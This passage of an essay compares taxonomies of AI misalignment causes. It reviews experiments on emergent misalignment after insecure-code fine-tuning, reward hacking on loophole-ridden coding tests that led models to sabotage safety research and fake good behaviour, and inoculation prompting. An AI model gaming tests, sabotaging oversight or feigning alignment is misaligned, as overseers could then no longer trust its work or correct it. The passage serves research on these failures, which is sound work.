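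The technical causes still have the unclear boundary described above. The grid also omits social causes, although the *Cheat sheet* found that competitive pressure was the factor these scenarios cited most often. Since the team collected only scenarios that end in catastrophe, the grid can't show how often the same causes don't lead to one. These causes had not led to catastrophe as of 2023; Hadshar found strong evidence that specification gaming happens, but no catastrophic examples.

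Hadshar treats the same classes as steps in one argument, in which a system acquires the wrong goal, seeks power to achieve it and disempowers humanity. At the time, the evidence for goal misgeneralisation was sparse and open to interpretation, and the case for power-seeking was mainly theoretical. Experiments since then have provided much more evidence about how a system acquires bad goals, and their results don't fit the older classes well.

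### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on examples of insecure code. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. The team called this **emergent misalignment**.

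*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls. Models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational material. "Trained on insecure code" is therefore too broad a class. "Trained to give insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it" is better, because the controls show that the context of the request matters.

Emergent misalignment is hard to place in the older schemes. It isn't specification gaming, because training didn't reward the model for telling someone to electrocute themselves. It looks more like goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues reserve that term for systems that received correct feedback, and here the researchers deliberately trained the model on bad examples.

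It may not be a single thing either. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on 3,202 test items outside the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase from 20% to 100%.

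Most earlier studies gave each model one overall score, often from just eight questions. That score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, but it often didn't show which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 on the eight questions across the eight models, but discrimination shifted by an average of 0.18.

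These differences are a good reason to record each behaviour separately, though they don't prove that there are several mechanisms. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

The average shift depended heavily on the starting model, ranging from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The training method may have reached too little of the Qwen model to change it, and part of Ministral's shift may reflect a loss of ability. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. As with the yellow-legged chickens, misalignment may require both a susceptible model and the data that triggers it, so a taxonomy should include both.

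Small details of the data can also produce misleading results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the training answers. With the lengths evened out, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

### When one failure causes another

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a case in which specification gaming came first and broader misalignment followed. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, on coding tasks whose tests a model could pass without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat in this way ("reward hacking") also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. The team then tried "inoculation prompting", which meant changing the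 training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated, but the broader misalignment mostly did not appear.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect. They combined ten measures of misalignment into one score and trained each version four or five times:

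| Training | Did the model learn to cheat? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with the loopholes closed | No | Low |
| Tests with loopholes | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Tests with loopholes, and a prompt that calls cheating acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never cheated |
| Documents that call cheating acceptable, then tests with loopholes | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 |

The result in the last row was surprising. The researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning, but it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. All four of its runs were more misaligned than all five of the others, which random variation would produce only one time in 126.

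Telling a model that cheating is acceptable reduced misalignment when the message was in the prompt and increased it when the message was in earlier training documents. A taxonomy that records only what the message said would put these two interventions in the same category, so it should also record where in training the message appeared.

Jose and Stastny suspect that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding cheating also strengthens other bad traits. They tested part of this idea by training a model on documents that linked cheating with consequentialism, the view that only results matter in ethics. After this model learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions, while a model that learned to cheat without the documents did not. This shows that a learned association can spread the effect of training from one trait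 to another, but it doesn't show that the same process explains the original result.

Other researchers have had less consistent results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a repeat of Anthropic's experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, using four open models. The models generally learned to cheat when the prompt described how, but the misalignment that followed varied. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Its rate was 65% on a test that gave it the chance to frame a colleague, and at most 5.5% on the others. That one test accounts for more than four-fifths of the average, so calling the result "broad misalignment" overstates its breadth.

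Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit in that study. The comparison used one small model and one run per prompt, with settings that the team later thought might have limited misalignment anyway, so it is weak evidence against the technique. Most other studies are more favourable:

- *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a prompt that called the model a "malicious, evil assistant" during training. In three settings, models that trained with it had much less emergent misalignment afterwards but kept the narrow behaviour they had learned.
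- Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour itself, such as cheating or sycophancy. In four settings, the models learned less of that behaviour without losing much useful ability.
- *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models cheated nearly 100% of the time with such a prompt and almost never after the researchers removed it.
- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the intervention to an earlier stage of training. After later training on risky advice, one model misbehaved at a rate of 0.17 outside that subject, compared with 0.41 without the intervention.

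The last result shows that an earlier intervention can work, so Jose and Stastny's failure may be specific to their documents or to cheating. A low score can also be misleading because, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, which then reappears in certain contexts. An investigator should record such a remedy as "reduced misalignment on these tests" and leave open whether it removed the cause.

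The main lesson for taxonomies is that one class of failure can lead to another. The loopholes are a flaw in the specification, the cheating is specification gaming, and the later sabotage resembles goal misgeneralisation. If coders may choose only one class, they can't record how these failures are connected. Someone who finds the sabotage under "inner misalignment" might then try to improve the model's values and never check the coding tests.

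The experiments also show that closing the loopholes in the tests prevents both the cheating and the misalignment that follows from it, while the prompt prevents only the misalignment. The taxonomy therefore needs to let an event in one record be a source in the next, and to credit closing the loopholes with its total effect, including the misalignment it prevents.

Some developers already classify the first link in useful detail. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a system made up of AI "organisations", describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks and groups the faults by mechanism instead of by collection. For example, some tasks contained their own answers, and others lacked information needed to solve them. An engineer can look for either fault before a model exploits it, and each suggests a definite repair.

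### A proposal for cause-based classes

*Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies think about alignment mainly as a problem of control. It traces this to lists of catastrophic outcomes, such as cyberattacks or AI that copies itself. If a list doesn't explain why an outcome would happen, the natural response is to contain it. The proposal that followed has five classes, each a deficiency inside the AI system:

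- **Goals:** the system represents its objectives imprecisely or extends them wrongly to new situations.
- **Boundaries:** it doesn't keep to the limits of its role or authority.
- **World model:** its picture of cause and effect is shallow or incoherent.
- **Self-model:** it misjudges its own abilities and limits.
- **Stability:** it behaves inconsistently over time or between contexts.

The proposal rightly distinguishes greater capability from a defect, and it accounts for several deficiencies combining in one disaster. It is also meant to add a layer of causes beneath the existing lists of risks, so a regulator could keep counting cyberattacks while a researcher studied which deficiencies led to them.

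The classes do badly on the checks. Words such as "imprecise", "shallow" and "wrongly" are judgements in hindsight, like "inadequate safeguards". The class for goals combines pursuit of a bad proxy with goal misgeneralisation, though the two may need different remedies. The classes also overlap, since a system that switches between incompatible objectives has both a goal problem and a stability problem. The proposal includes no cases, measurements or tests with coders that might settle such questions.

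The restriction to internal properties is a more serious weakness. Under the proposal, users, deployment and governance can amplify a risk but not cause it. On the interventionist account, however, a missing human review can be a cause. In the reward hacking experiments, the loopholes were in the coding tests, outside the model. The proposal supports changes to training as remedies, but it has no class for the fault that those changes would repair.

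### What the older divisions are good for

None of the schemes passes all the checks:

| Scheme | Cause defined without the harm | One stage per class | One change per class | Harmless cases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer and inner misalignment | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Specification, robustness and assurance | Doesn't sort by cause | No | No | No |
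| Kenton and colleagues' causes and paths | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| The five deficiencies | No | Partly | No | No |

But researchers didn't design most of these divisions to classify incidents. Ortega and Maini, quoted in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, hoped that their three areas would provide "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research". Kenton and colleagues likewise wanted to help researchers generate projects and set priorities. A research area needs people with related questions and methods, who can learn from each other even if the failures they study have different causes. For instance, tools for inspecting a model's internal activity could help with both a flawed reward and a misgeneralised goal.

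The divisions have also led to better experiments. Once researchers had a name for failures that occur despite a correct reward, they could build small games with a reward they knew was correct and change something else. Shah and colleagues used this approach to find that longer training games solved the problem with the shields. An imprecise class can therefore still help researchers begin looking for a cause.

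CSET has used the categories of specification, robustness and assurance to explain AI safety to policymakers. The categories are simple enough for that purpose, and a regulator can ask a company for evidence on each. CSET notes that they leave out other challenges, such as fitting AI into existing systems and training operators. Like the other alignment schemes, this one would need a separate list of harms before a regulator could use it to decide which incidents companies must report.

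| User | What they need to find out | Best starting point | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | Which link in the chain to test next | Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation; Kenton and colleagues' paths for future systems | Links between classes, separate scores for each behaviour, and training runs that went well |
| Developer | What to change in the training or the tests | Faults grouped by mechanism, as in *Avalon-M1* | A check on whether each repair also reduces misbehaviour elsewhere |
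| Regulator | What evidence to require, and from whom | Specification, robustness and assurance | Harms, responsible parties, and causes outside the model, such as competition and poor training of operators |
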